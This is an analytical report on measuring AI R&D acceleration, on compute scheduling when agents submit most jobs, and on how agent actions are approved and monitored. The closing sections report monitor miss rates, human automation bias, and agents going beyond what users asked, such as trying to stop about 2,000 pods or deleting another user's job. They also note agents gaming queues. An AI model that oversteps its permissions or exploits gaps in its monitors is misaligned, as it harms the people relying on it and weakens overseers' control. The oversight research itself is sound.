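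*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet, Google's parent company, as stating that AI generates half of the new code at Google. That figure covers all of Google, including products like advertising and maps, so it gives little idea of what agents do at DeepMind.

### From more code to more research

Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, as 박정환 notes. It also reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average from 2021 to 2024.

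Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to calculate what this means for research. Kwa first used a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

U = M^β

U is the increase in a researcher's total output, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Eight times as much code would then mean just under three times as much research, assuming AI speeds up only coding.

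This formula assumes a particular relationship between code and other work. Kwa used a more general formula with an elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is low, the two are strong complements, and more code is of little use until someone has time to think about the results. When σ is high, they are close substitutes, and researchers can do almost as well by spending all their time writing code.

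| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes because the two effects nearly cancel out. If code and thinking are complements, researchers spend less time coding, so producing eight times the code required an enormous speed-up per hour, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code and thinking are substitutes, researchers have nearly doubled their coding time, so the speed-up per hour must be much smaller.

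The result is less certain than it looks in the table, because all of it depends on M = 8, and AI may write longer code to do the same thing. In an earlier METR experiment, developers' completed work was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long for the same work, useful output rose by a factor of about 4.4 instead of 8. Kwa's more detailed model, in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, then gives an increase by a factor of only 1.84 to 2.08.

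Researchers may also be using agents to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa mentions a colleague's tool for drawing the dependencies between tasks in a project. An unnecessary diagram takes almost no computing power, but when an agent makes it just as easy to launch an unnecessary experiment, that experiment uses chips that someone else could have used.

Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with it. Research also needs compute as well as labour, so an increase in researchers' output doesn't speed up progress by the same factor if compute stays fixed. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, under which progress grows with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With compute held constant, a 2.83-fold increase in researchers' output would make progress only 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55).

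Compute has also been growing. Kwa assumes that it triples each year, which under the same rule multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year even if agents contribute nothing. This is another reason for caution about OpenAI's record number of experiments.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to study progress there, with access to internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the study, and they held about 15 interviews. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

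Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only tasks where someone can clearly define and grade the result.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

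*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that that interval reflects the error in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

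METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause, but the staff had no agreed view.

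Brinsa reports another researcher's account, in which staff once left some experiments undone because coding a single idea could take a day or two. With AI help, they now try far more. Agents can therefore increase the demand for chips even when people choose every experiment, because they make experiments quicker to code.

Even so, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, which agrees with Anthropic's finding of no work at AL5. Researchers described "signs of life" that this might change soon.

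### How much faster researchers feel

Staff at Anthropic gave much higher estimates of their own speed, saying in informal Slack polls in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Under Greenblatt's rule, a true twelvefold increase in researchers' output would speed up progress by 12^0.55, or 3.9 times, which is above the top of METR's range.

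The gap has at least two likely causes. An agent may make someone 12 times faster at the tasks they give it without speeding up their decisions about what to try or shortening their wait for chips. People are also bad at judging their own speed. In an earlier METR study, which Kwa describes, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff, so the error may be smaller now.

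Anthropic has relied on a flawed survey before. Its February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that its models were not close to automating research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the report and criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but on the basis of other evidence.

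### What Anthropic redacted

The public cannot properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details could help other labs go faster.

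That concern is reasonable, since a rival would like to know where Anthropic's bottlenecks are. But the same details would show whether researchers are waiting for chips or for people, which an outsider needs to know to judge how agents affect the rationing of compute.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check by METR of how the company divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR was midway through and had not reached a conclusion, so it never verified the shares that Anthropic had published in September.

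The company's private estimate was less reassuring than its public one. In August it told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Nothing in the public statement was false, but readers could easily have imagined a much lower number.

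The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for research acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

### Fourteen proposed metrics

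In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed a broader set of 14 metrics, divided into four types. They want to track how far AI has automated AI research, how fast AI is progressing, and the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets.

| Type | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; how it compares with people and mixed teams; whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; signs of misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in compute needed for a given performance |
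| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work under different levels of oversight; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; how compute is distributed; compute's share of R&D spending; what agents may do with and without approval |

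Labs have since started to publish some of these metrics. Anthropic's compute shares are a narrow version of the twelfth metric, the distribution of compute. OpenAI's November update has sections on how researchers spend their time and on agent use relative to labour costs.

The thirteenth metric, compute's share of R&D spending, is simple to calculate but hard to interpret. A lab that spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff has a share of 80%. If it spends another $2 billion on compute, the share rises to 83%, whether the money goes to running agents or to a larger training run with no agents involved.

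The distribution of compute would distinguish those two cases, because Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift compute towards inference inside the company. It would include the chips that account for OpenAI's $600 and $7,000 a day. It wouldn't necessarily show who chose an experiment, since the learning-rate test's 768 GPU-hours would count as experimental training whoever chose it.

Two other metrics come closer to answering that question. One is a survey of how AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as setting research priorities or starting training runs. Chan and colleagues suggest running it each time people make such a decision, which would reveal an agent's influence even when a person gives the final approval. The other is a list of the actions agents are allowed to take at each level of human review. This list could show that agents are allowed to launch 64-chip jobs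 without asking, but not how often they do.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics, including the distribution of compute, and perhaps release only industry-wide totals. They also stress that the metrics are most useful together. For example, more AI involvement in important decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI's work were also rising.

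### The two missing numbers

No lab appears to publish how many jobs its agents submit or how many GPU-hours they decide to use. OpenAI's figure for experiments per person is the closest to a count of jobs. OpenAI also published how GPU allocation changed between classes of model during its summer restrictions, but it grouped the GPUs by model, not by who had decided to use them. Kavukcuoglu's statement is about the GPU-hours that agents decide to use, but it doesn't give the number.

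Anthropic probably knows roughly how much compute its AI-driven R&D uses, because it reported safety's share of that compute and couldn't have calculated the share without the total. The published percentages give outsiders only an upper limit, about half of the company's R&D compute in one week of July. Even the exact total would include experiments that people chose and Claude only carried out.

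Labs should be able to count agents' jobs fairly easily. A scheduler already records who submitted each job and the computing resources it used. But an agent may submit jobs under its user's name, as it does on Harvard's cluster, so the lab would need to label the jobs that agents submit. It could then also add up the GPU-hours those jobs used.

Finding out which GPU-hours went to experiments that agents chose takes more work, because the scheduler doesn't record where an idea came from. A lab could require each job to name the person or agent that proposed it and the person, if any, who approved it. Researchers would sometimes disagree about who chose an experiment. If an agent lists 20 possible experiments and a researcher glances at the list and picks the first three, the form would credit the choice to the researcher, although the agent did most of the choosing.

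## What happens to queues and budgets when agents submit most jobs

If agents submitted nearly all the jobs in a lab's queue, its researchers might still get all their own experiments run, or hardly any of them. The outcome depends mostly on whose compute budget the agents' jobs count against.

### Who pays for an agent's jobs

A hypothetical cluster of 1,000 GPUs can supply 24,000 GPU-hours a day. If every job takes 32 GPU-hours, for instance eight GPUs for four hours, the cluster can run 750 jobs a day. Twenty people submit five jobs each a day, 100 in total. They also run 200 agents, which submit 20 jobs each a day, 4,000 in total. Daily demand is therefore 131,200 GPU-hours, about 5.5 times the cluster's capacity.

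If the queue picks jobs without regard to owner, each job has an 18% chance of running, and about 18 of the 100 human jobs run. Agents get most of the slots because they submit most of the jobs, even though nobody decided to put them first.

The lab could instead give every person and every agent an equal share. Each of the 220 claimants would get about 109 GPU-hours, enough for 3.4 jobs, so about 68 human jobs would run. But this rule rewards anyone who starts more agents. If each agent started nine helpers with shares of their own, the cluster would have 2,020 claimants and only about seven human jobs would run, fewer than with no fairness rule.

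If agents' jobs count against the 20 people's own budgets, each person has 1,200 GPU-hours a day to divide, however many agents they run. A person's own five jobs take 160 GPU-hours, which leaves 1,040 for the agents. All 100 human jobs can run only if people rank their own jobs first. Otherwise, each person's five jobs compete with 200 from their agents, and the number of human jobs that run falls back to 18.

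| Who pays for an agent's jobs | Human jobs run, of 100 | Agent jobs run, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the queue ignores owners | 18 | 732 |
| The agent, from an equal share of its own | 68 | 682 |
| The agent, after each one starts nine helpers with shares | 7 | 743 |
| The person, without ranking their own jobs first | 18 | 732 |
| The person, with their own jobs first | 100 | 650 |

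Personal budgets also prevent one person from getting a larger share of the cluster by running more agents. Suppose one person runs 105 of the agents and the other 19 people run five each. In a queue that ignores owners, that person's jobs would get about half of the cluster. With personal budgets, they would get 5%, like everyone else's.

The invented agents are busier than at least one real one. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that submitted about 150 jobs in ten weeks and used about 2,400 GPU-hours, or 34 GPU-hours a day. Two hundred agents like that would use less than 7,000 GPU-hours a day, and the invented cluster would have room for everyone's jobs. SkyPilot's agent submitted jobs far faster, but they were tiny. A cluster runs short of chips when agents both submit jobs quickly and are free to request many chips.

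### Measurements from Harvard

Users who ran coding agents accounted for 55.8% of jobs and 42.7% of GPU-hours on Harvard's FASRC cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026, although they made up only 19.5% of the users observed (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, 2026). Per person, they submitted about five times as many jobs as other users and used about three times as many GPU-hours.

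Agents may not have caused all of that difference, because researchers with the most computing to do may also have been the first to adopt them. It is also hard to tell which activity came from an agent, because agents and people use the same accounts. Zheng and colleagues had to infer this by tracing the program that started the activity.

The cluster as a whole was not overloaded. Its users consumed 724,120 GPU-hours, about 58% of what 2,000 GPUs could supply in that time. The study therefore shows how agents behave on a shared cluster, but not what happens to people's jobs when demand is several times supply.

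Agents put more pressure on the scheduler than people did. They made 3.18 status queries per job, compared with 1.87 for people, and cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3%. A third of their jobs finished within a minute. Some of this was useful trial and error. After a job ran out of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request 3% of the time, while people did so 40% of the time. But agents don't retain what they learn between sessions, and 57% of the agent users who had failures had the same failure on separate occasions.

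### Problems that personal budgets don't solve

Under a personal budget, splitting work into small jobs doesn't save GPU-hours, but it can get the work started sooner. NVIDIA describes two teams with equal priority, one with a stream of small jobs and one with a single large job. Whenever a few chips come free, a small job takes them, so the large job can wait indefinitely. On the invented cluster, a series of eight-chip jobs could keep delaying the 64-chip learning-rate test in this way. NVIDIA's remedy is fair-share scheduling based on past use.

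Clusters often have a faster queue for short test jobs, which gives agents another reason to split long jobs. Zheng and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that cuts a long run into five-minute pieces and saves its progress between them. They also found actual agents running production work in the queue reserved for tests.

Claims of urgency are also easy to inflate. *SAGA* (2026), a scheduler for the computing that agents' own models need, ranks each tenant (a user or team) by adding up the following quantity for all its unfinished tasks:

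urgency = GPU time still needed ÷ time left until the deadline

A task that needs 32 more GPU-hours adds 2 to the tenant's score if it is due in 16 hours, and 8 if it is due in four. A tenant that sets its own deadlines can therefore quadruple a task's weight by entering a shorter one. It can also raise its score by starting more tasks, whereas fair share would penalise the extra use. Deadlines make sense when a customer is waiting for an answer, but few research experiments have a deadline that anyone else could check.

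Agents also use quota that people previously left idle. Before the agents arrived, the 20 people on the hypothetical cluster used 3,200 GPU-hours a day, 13% of the total. Someone with a 5,000 GPU-hour experiment could borrow idle chips and finish within a day. Once agents fill everyone's quota, the same experiment takes more than four days of its owner's quota, even though nobody has exceeded a limit.

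*AlphaLab* (2026) describes a system of agents for optimisation research. Its dispatcher, an ordinary program, gives each freed GPU to the next task so that the cluster never sits idle between experiments. A campaign is supposed to end after 20 experiments in a row without improvement, but every reported campaign ran until it had used its whole budget. This matters for a lab that promises its teams more quota than its machines can supply, as Google did in Borg's lower priority bands, because the lab depends on some of that quota going unused.

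A personal budget works only if each agent has a known owner. Computing centres make users answerable for their agents. Under the *AI agent guide* from LUMI, a European supercomputing centre, every command an agent runs counts as the user's own. NERSC holds users responsible for the resources their agents use, and Purdue RCAC requires agents' jobs to name the correct account and service class.

These rules work for an agent that one person started. They are harder to apply to an agent that serves three teams, or to a helper that another agent started for a project that has since changed hands. A lab could have each helper inherit the account of whatever started it, so that every helper traces back to a named person, but the teams would still have to agree on whose budget covers a shared agent.

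### Giving agents the leftover chips

A lab can avoid much of this by letting agents use only chips that nobody else wants at the moment. Runway, which trains video models, used Kueue to build such a pool for all its interruptible work. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) gives an example with three teams that have reserved 80, 40 and 32 GPUs. The first team is using 64 of its GPUs, the second 24 and the third none, so the pool can borrow the 64 that are idle.

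The arrangement raised Runway's GPU utilisation by more than 20 percentage points. But a team can wait 20 to 30 minutes to get its chips back, because the jobs running on them take time to shut down. Researchers also had to accept interruptions and write code that saved its progress often.

LinkedIn does something similar specifically for agents. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that borrow idle GPUs from the company's production clusters and give them up when production needs them. An interruption stops only the experiment, while the agent keeps running and retains its files and its record of past experiments.

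On the invented cluster, a leftover pool would run all 100 human jobs and 650 agent jobs. This matches the result of personal budgets with careful ranking, but nobody has to rank anything. However, a person in a hurry can submit an agent's job as their own, and the pool offers no good way to choose which 650 of the 4,000 agent jobs to run.

### Caps and prices

LinkedIn also limits each agent search, usually to four experiments at a time, and gives it a budget in clock hours. The agent waits for all the experiments in a round to finish before it starts the next round. This makes comparisons fair because every candidate builds on the same model, but a slow experiment leaves the other slots empty. In a trial on 100 production pipelines, the system improved the main measure for 28.

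Whether a cap applies to each agent or each person matters as much as the number of jobs it allows. If each of the 200 hypothetical agents could run four eight-chip jobs at once, they could ask for 6,400 chips on a cluster with 1,000. A cap of four agent jobs per person would hold them to 640 chips and leave 360 for people's own work. But people need only 3,200 of the 8,640 GPU-hours that those 360 chips provide each day, so the other 5,440 would go unused. Combining the cap with a preemptible queue, as Lambda did, avoids this waste, but a cap on the number of jobs still doesn't limit their size.

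Prices make people weigh the cost of each request themselves. Google tried this long before research agents existed. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an internal auction in which users bid for long-term quotas. The software simulated a clock auction, raising the price of each oversubscribed resource in steps until demand no longer exceeded supply. A team that saw a high price in one cluster could switch to a cheaper one.

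The auction set quotas rather than the order of individual jobs, which suits people who plan months ahead. A lab could let agents bid for chips every few minutes, but prices limit an agent's use of chips only if its owner has a fixed budget and better ways to spend it. Even then, a team with ten times the budget would outbid the others, however poor its experiments were.

Under the University of Chicago's *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy*, jobs in the default tier reduce the user's fair share the least, but the scheduler may interrupt them. Faster or better-protected tiers reduce it more. If agents' jobs count against their owner, a person who marks all of them as urgent will soon have a lower place in the queue.

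### Ranking experiments by their likely value

None of these remedies identifies the best experiments. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) at Meta and the University of Oxford describe a model built to do that before an agent uses its compute. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate solutions. The model compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner in full.

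They tested this on 20 machine-learning tasks, each with one H200 GPU for 24 hours. A score of 1 matches the best published result.

| How the agent chose what to run | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model that read the plans, the code and past results | 0.711 |
| A model that also ran small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Running every candidate and keeping the best, with only the winner's time counted | 0.748 |

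Both models reached the random method's final score in about 15 hours, saving more than a third of the compute. The pilot experiments slowed the agent at first but produced the better final result.

This does use value estimates, but only within one agent's own search, where the agent has no reason to exaggerate. If teams had to attach estimates to their requests, each would have an incentive to inflate them. Foster and colleagues also found that language models were unreliable at predicting absolute results, so they asked for comparisons instead. Comparing two versions of the same model is much easier than comparing a learning-rate test with a safety experiment.

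Better predictions would save even more compute, because labs don't need to run experiments whose results they already know. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well AI models predict the scores of machine-learning experiments, compared with a baseline that repeats the previous score. The models have closed half of the gap between the baseline's error and the lowest error possible given the random variation between repeated experiments. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

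### AI inside the scheduler

AI can also improve the scheduler. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent, writes many versions of a program, tests them and builds on the best. It found a simple rule that helps Borg assign work to machines more efficiently. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

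For a company of Google's size, 0.7% is a lot of computing. On the invented cluster, it would be 168 GPU-hours a day, enough for about five more jobs, while more than 3,300 would still be waiting. The rule lets the same machines do more work, but people still decide each team's quota.

Google has since applied AlphaEvolve to other parts of its systems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes it as a core component of the company's infrastructure. For example, it took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that used to take people months.

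Other systems put AI on the user's side of the queue. *Diamond Agent* (2026) presents an agent that reads a description of a job, estimates how many processors and how much memory it needs, and picks one of several supercomputers to run it. Its tests covered four machines at three centres. In those tests, extra resources counted as useful only if each doubling made a job at least 1.25 times as fast and the added capacity was at least 50% efficient.

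A choice that helps one user may still be bad for the cluster as a whole. A job that runs 1.5 times as fast on twice as many chips uses a third more GPU-hours. And if every user's agent sends work to the shortest queue, that queue will get longer.

### Whether extra agents help when chips are scarce

All these rules divide the same 24,000 GPU-hours. If the 20 people started another 200 agents, the cluster would receive 8,100 jobs a day and still run 750. The new agents would help only if the best 650 of 8,000 proposals were better than the best 650 of 4,000.

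Adding agents can leave less compute for experiments, because the agents' own models also need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's July statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but the statement doesn't give the final figure.

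Whether labour can replace compute in AI research is an old question with a new urgency. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution that Kwa applied to code and thinking. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied it to research compute (K) and labour (L). Their formula for total research effort is:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

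The weight γ reflects the importance of compute. With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, extra labour would multiply research effort as follows:

| σ | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is high, researchers or agents can make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments and choosing more carefully among them. When σ is low, they soon have more good ideas than they can test.

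Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more compute per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which means labour and compute are good substitutes.

But the companies' models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the best current model needed more compute each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

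Compute took a growing share of companies' spending while the price of a calculation fell and the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The same spending records can therefore support two answers about whether compute replaces other inputs. If the price is measured per calculation, companies spent a larger share on compute as it got cheaper, which means they were using it to replace something else. If it is measured per near-frontier experiment, the share grew as the price rose, which means they probably can't do without compute.

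Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong. The headcounts also included staff who do no research.

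Later forecasts have mostly assumed an answer instead of measuring one. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in compute drives improvements in algorithms, which rules out runaway progress from software alone. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, 2026) takes a middle position, equivalent to a σ of 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* holds compute for experiments constant and examines how much software progress could still accelerate as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experimental compute could be a bottleneck but leaves that constraint out of its model.

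In a newer paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe Whitfill and Wu's 2025 findings as inconclusive. They also examine when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They roughly estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Even if AI had made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, as an internal survey suggested, the gain would be only 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). They think the fourfold figure is too high but that the gain per point is rising.

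The result depends heavily on surveys of productivity. If researchers had become 12 times as productive over the same 16 points, the gain would be 17% per point, above the threshold. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold increase in informal polls in October, but for a newer model that presumably scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the true gain per point would be lower than 17%.

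There is some direct evidence that better judgement can save compute. Preference models built by Foster and colleagues saved more than a third of the compute on tasks that fit on one GPU for a day. These savings may not carry over to frontier training. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found algorithmic progress since the early models has been about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best ideas show their value only in large runs, agents can't find them with small tests alone.

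The supply of chips can also change. Better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute, but the customers who provide that revenue also compete with researchers for chips. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* describes Google's own researchers queueing for the chips left after sales to outside companies.

In a 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that they did not find the evidence for any proposed bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. That seems a fair reading of such thin data, but it gives a lab little guidance on whether to spend its next dollar on agents or on chips for experiments.

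To measure how labour and compute affect research progress, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Using agents for the extra labour would make this cheaper. A lab could also ask its managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This would be cheaper still, but their guesses may be no more reliable than researchers' estimates of their own speed.

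## How agent-launched work is approved and monitored

On the invented cluster, 20 people run 200 agents that submit 4,000 jobs a day. If a person had to approve every job, each would have 200 requests a day, which would take more than three hours at a minute per request. Agents also edit code, install software, move data and cancel jobs, and any of these actions can do damage.

A lab can have people approve every action or only the large ones. It can also have software check each action before it takes effect, or review the records afterwards. Anthropic uses several of these methods at once. Much of the public evidence about them also comes from Anthropic, which sells the agents it tested.

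| Form of review | What happens to the learning-rate test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The agent asks before it edits the script and again before it submits the job | A person's attention, many times a day |
| Approval above a size threshold | The agent runs the five-minute trial freely but asks before it takes 64 chips for 12 hours | A wait, perhaps until morning |
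| Automatic check before the action | Another AI model allows or blocks the command that submits the job | Extra model calls and some wrong blocks |
| Review of records afterwards | Software or a person reads the log once the run is over | Any GPU-hours a bad run has already used |

### Approval before each action

Claude Code's manual mode works only if people read each request before they accept it.

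Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would accept nearly all of them too. But in June 2026, about half of command-line users had also written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

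Anthropic tested whether people read approval requests by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Someone who approves 200 jobs a day, spending a minute on each, would pass the 50th within an hour.

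Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it enough. The testers had less to lose than a working researcher because they were working in a test environment rather than their own code. A researcher whose quota is at stake might well read more carefully. But low stakes don't explain the decline, because the stakes were the same at the end of a session as at the start.

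Anthropic has also studied how people supervise Claude Code in practice. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the results, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is a sensible way to supervise an agent from the keyboard, but it doesn't help when an agent submits jobs overnight and nobody is watching.

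Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), which reports on the same study. Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over those months, so the staff may have had less to correct.

### Approval above a size threshold

People are much more critical of an agent's larger requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. Some users probably rejected a plan only because they preferred another approach, but they still had to read the plan to decide that.

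Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests a reason for the difference. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. People who are asked to approve a single command are therefore reviewing details they have already delegated, whereas those reviewing a plan are considering a choice they still see as their own.

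A size threshold applies the same idea to compute by letting the agent run small jobs freely but requiring a person's approval for large ones. This could save a lot of reviewing, because most jobs are small. If the 4,000 daily agent jobs on the invented cluster had the same spread of sizes as the jobs on Meta's clusters, a threshold of one eight-GPU server would leave fewer than 400 for people to approve, or under 20 per person. Those jobs would account for more than 90% of the chip time.

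The lab would also need a limit on total use. An agent that runs 200 jobs of four GPU-hours each uses slightly more compute than the learning-rate test, even though no single job would reach the threshold.

The amount of compute a command uses is also a poor guide to the harm it could do. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop programs across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Deleting a job takes almost no compute, so a rule based on GPU-hours would have allowed the command, but an automatic check blocked it.

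### Automatic checks before an action takes effect

A monitor is a system, usually another AI model, that checks an agent's actions before or after they take effect. In Claude Code's auto mode, which is the default for Anthropic's staff, the monitor is a classifier that allows or blocks an action before it happens. The agent can read files and edit code inside its project without a check. The classifier checks most other actions, including commands that submit or cancel jobs.

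The classifier compares the action with what the user asked for. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user told an agent to cancel a job, and the agent searched the cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier is meant to block the deletion because the job might belong to someone else. It uses only the user's messages and the agent's actions, since the agent's explanations could be persuasive but wrong.

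A quick filter, tuned to err on the side of blocking, first screens each of these actions. A slower check then reviews whatever the filter blocked. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its staff. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%.

The slower check also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted, and the share the system missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

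When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person. If the agent is running unattended, its process ends instead. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would still reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 checked actions, which could interrupt a run that lasts for days.

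Agents also hand work to helpers, sometimes dozens of tasks at a time. Wheatley reports that this is one reason Anthropic measures oversight. When an agent hands over a task, auto mode checks whether the user wanted it done, and it checks the helper's actions again when the results come back.

Anthropic also ran the dangerous commands from its experiment with the 1,053 testers through auto mode. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the human tester had accepted. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

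Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Those commands were also designed to be clearly dangerous. The 52 real cases, in which the agent was trying to be helpful, are probably closer to what happens in research.

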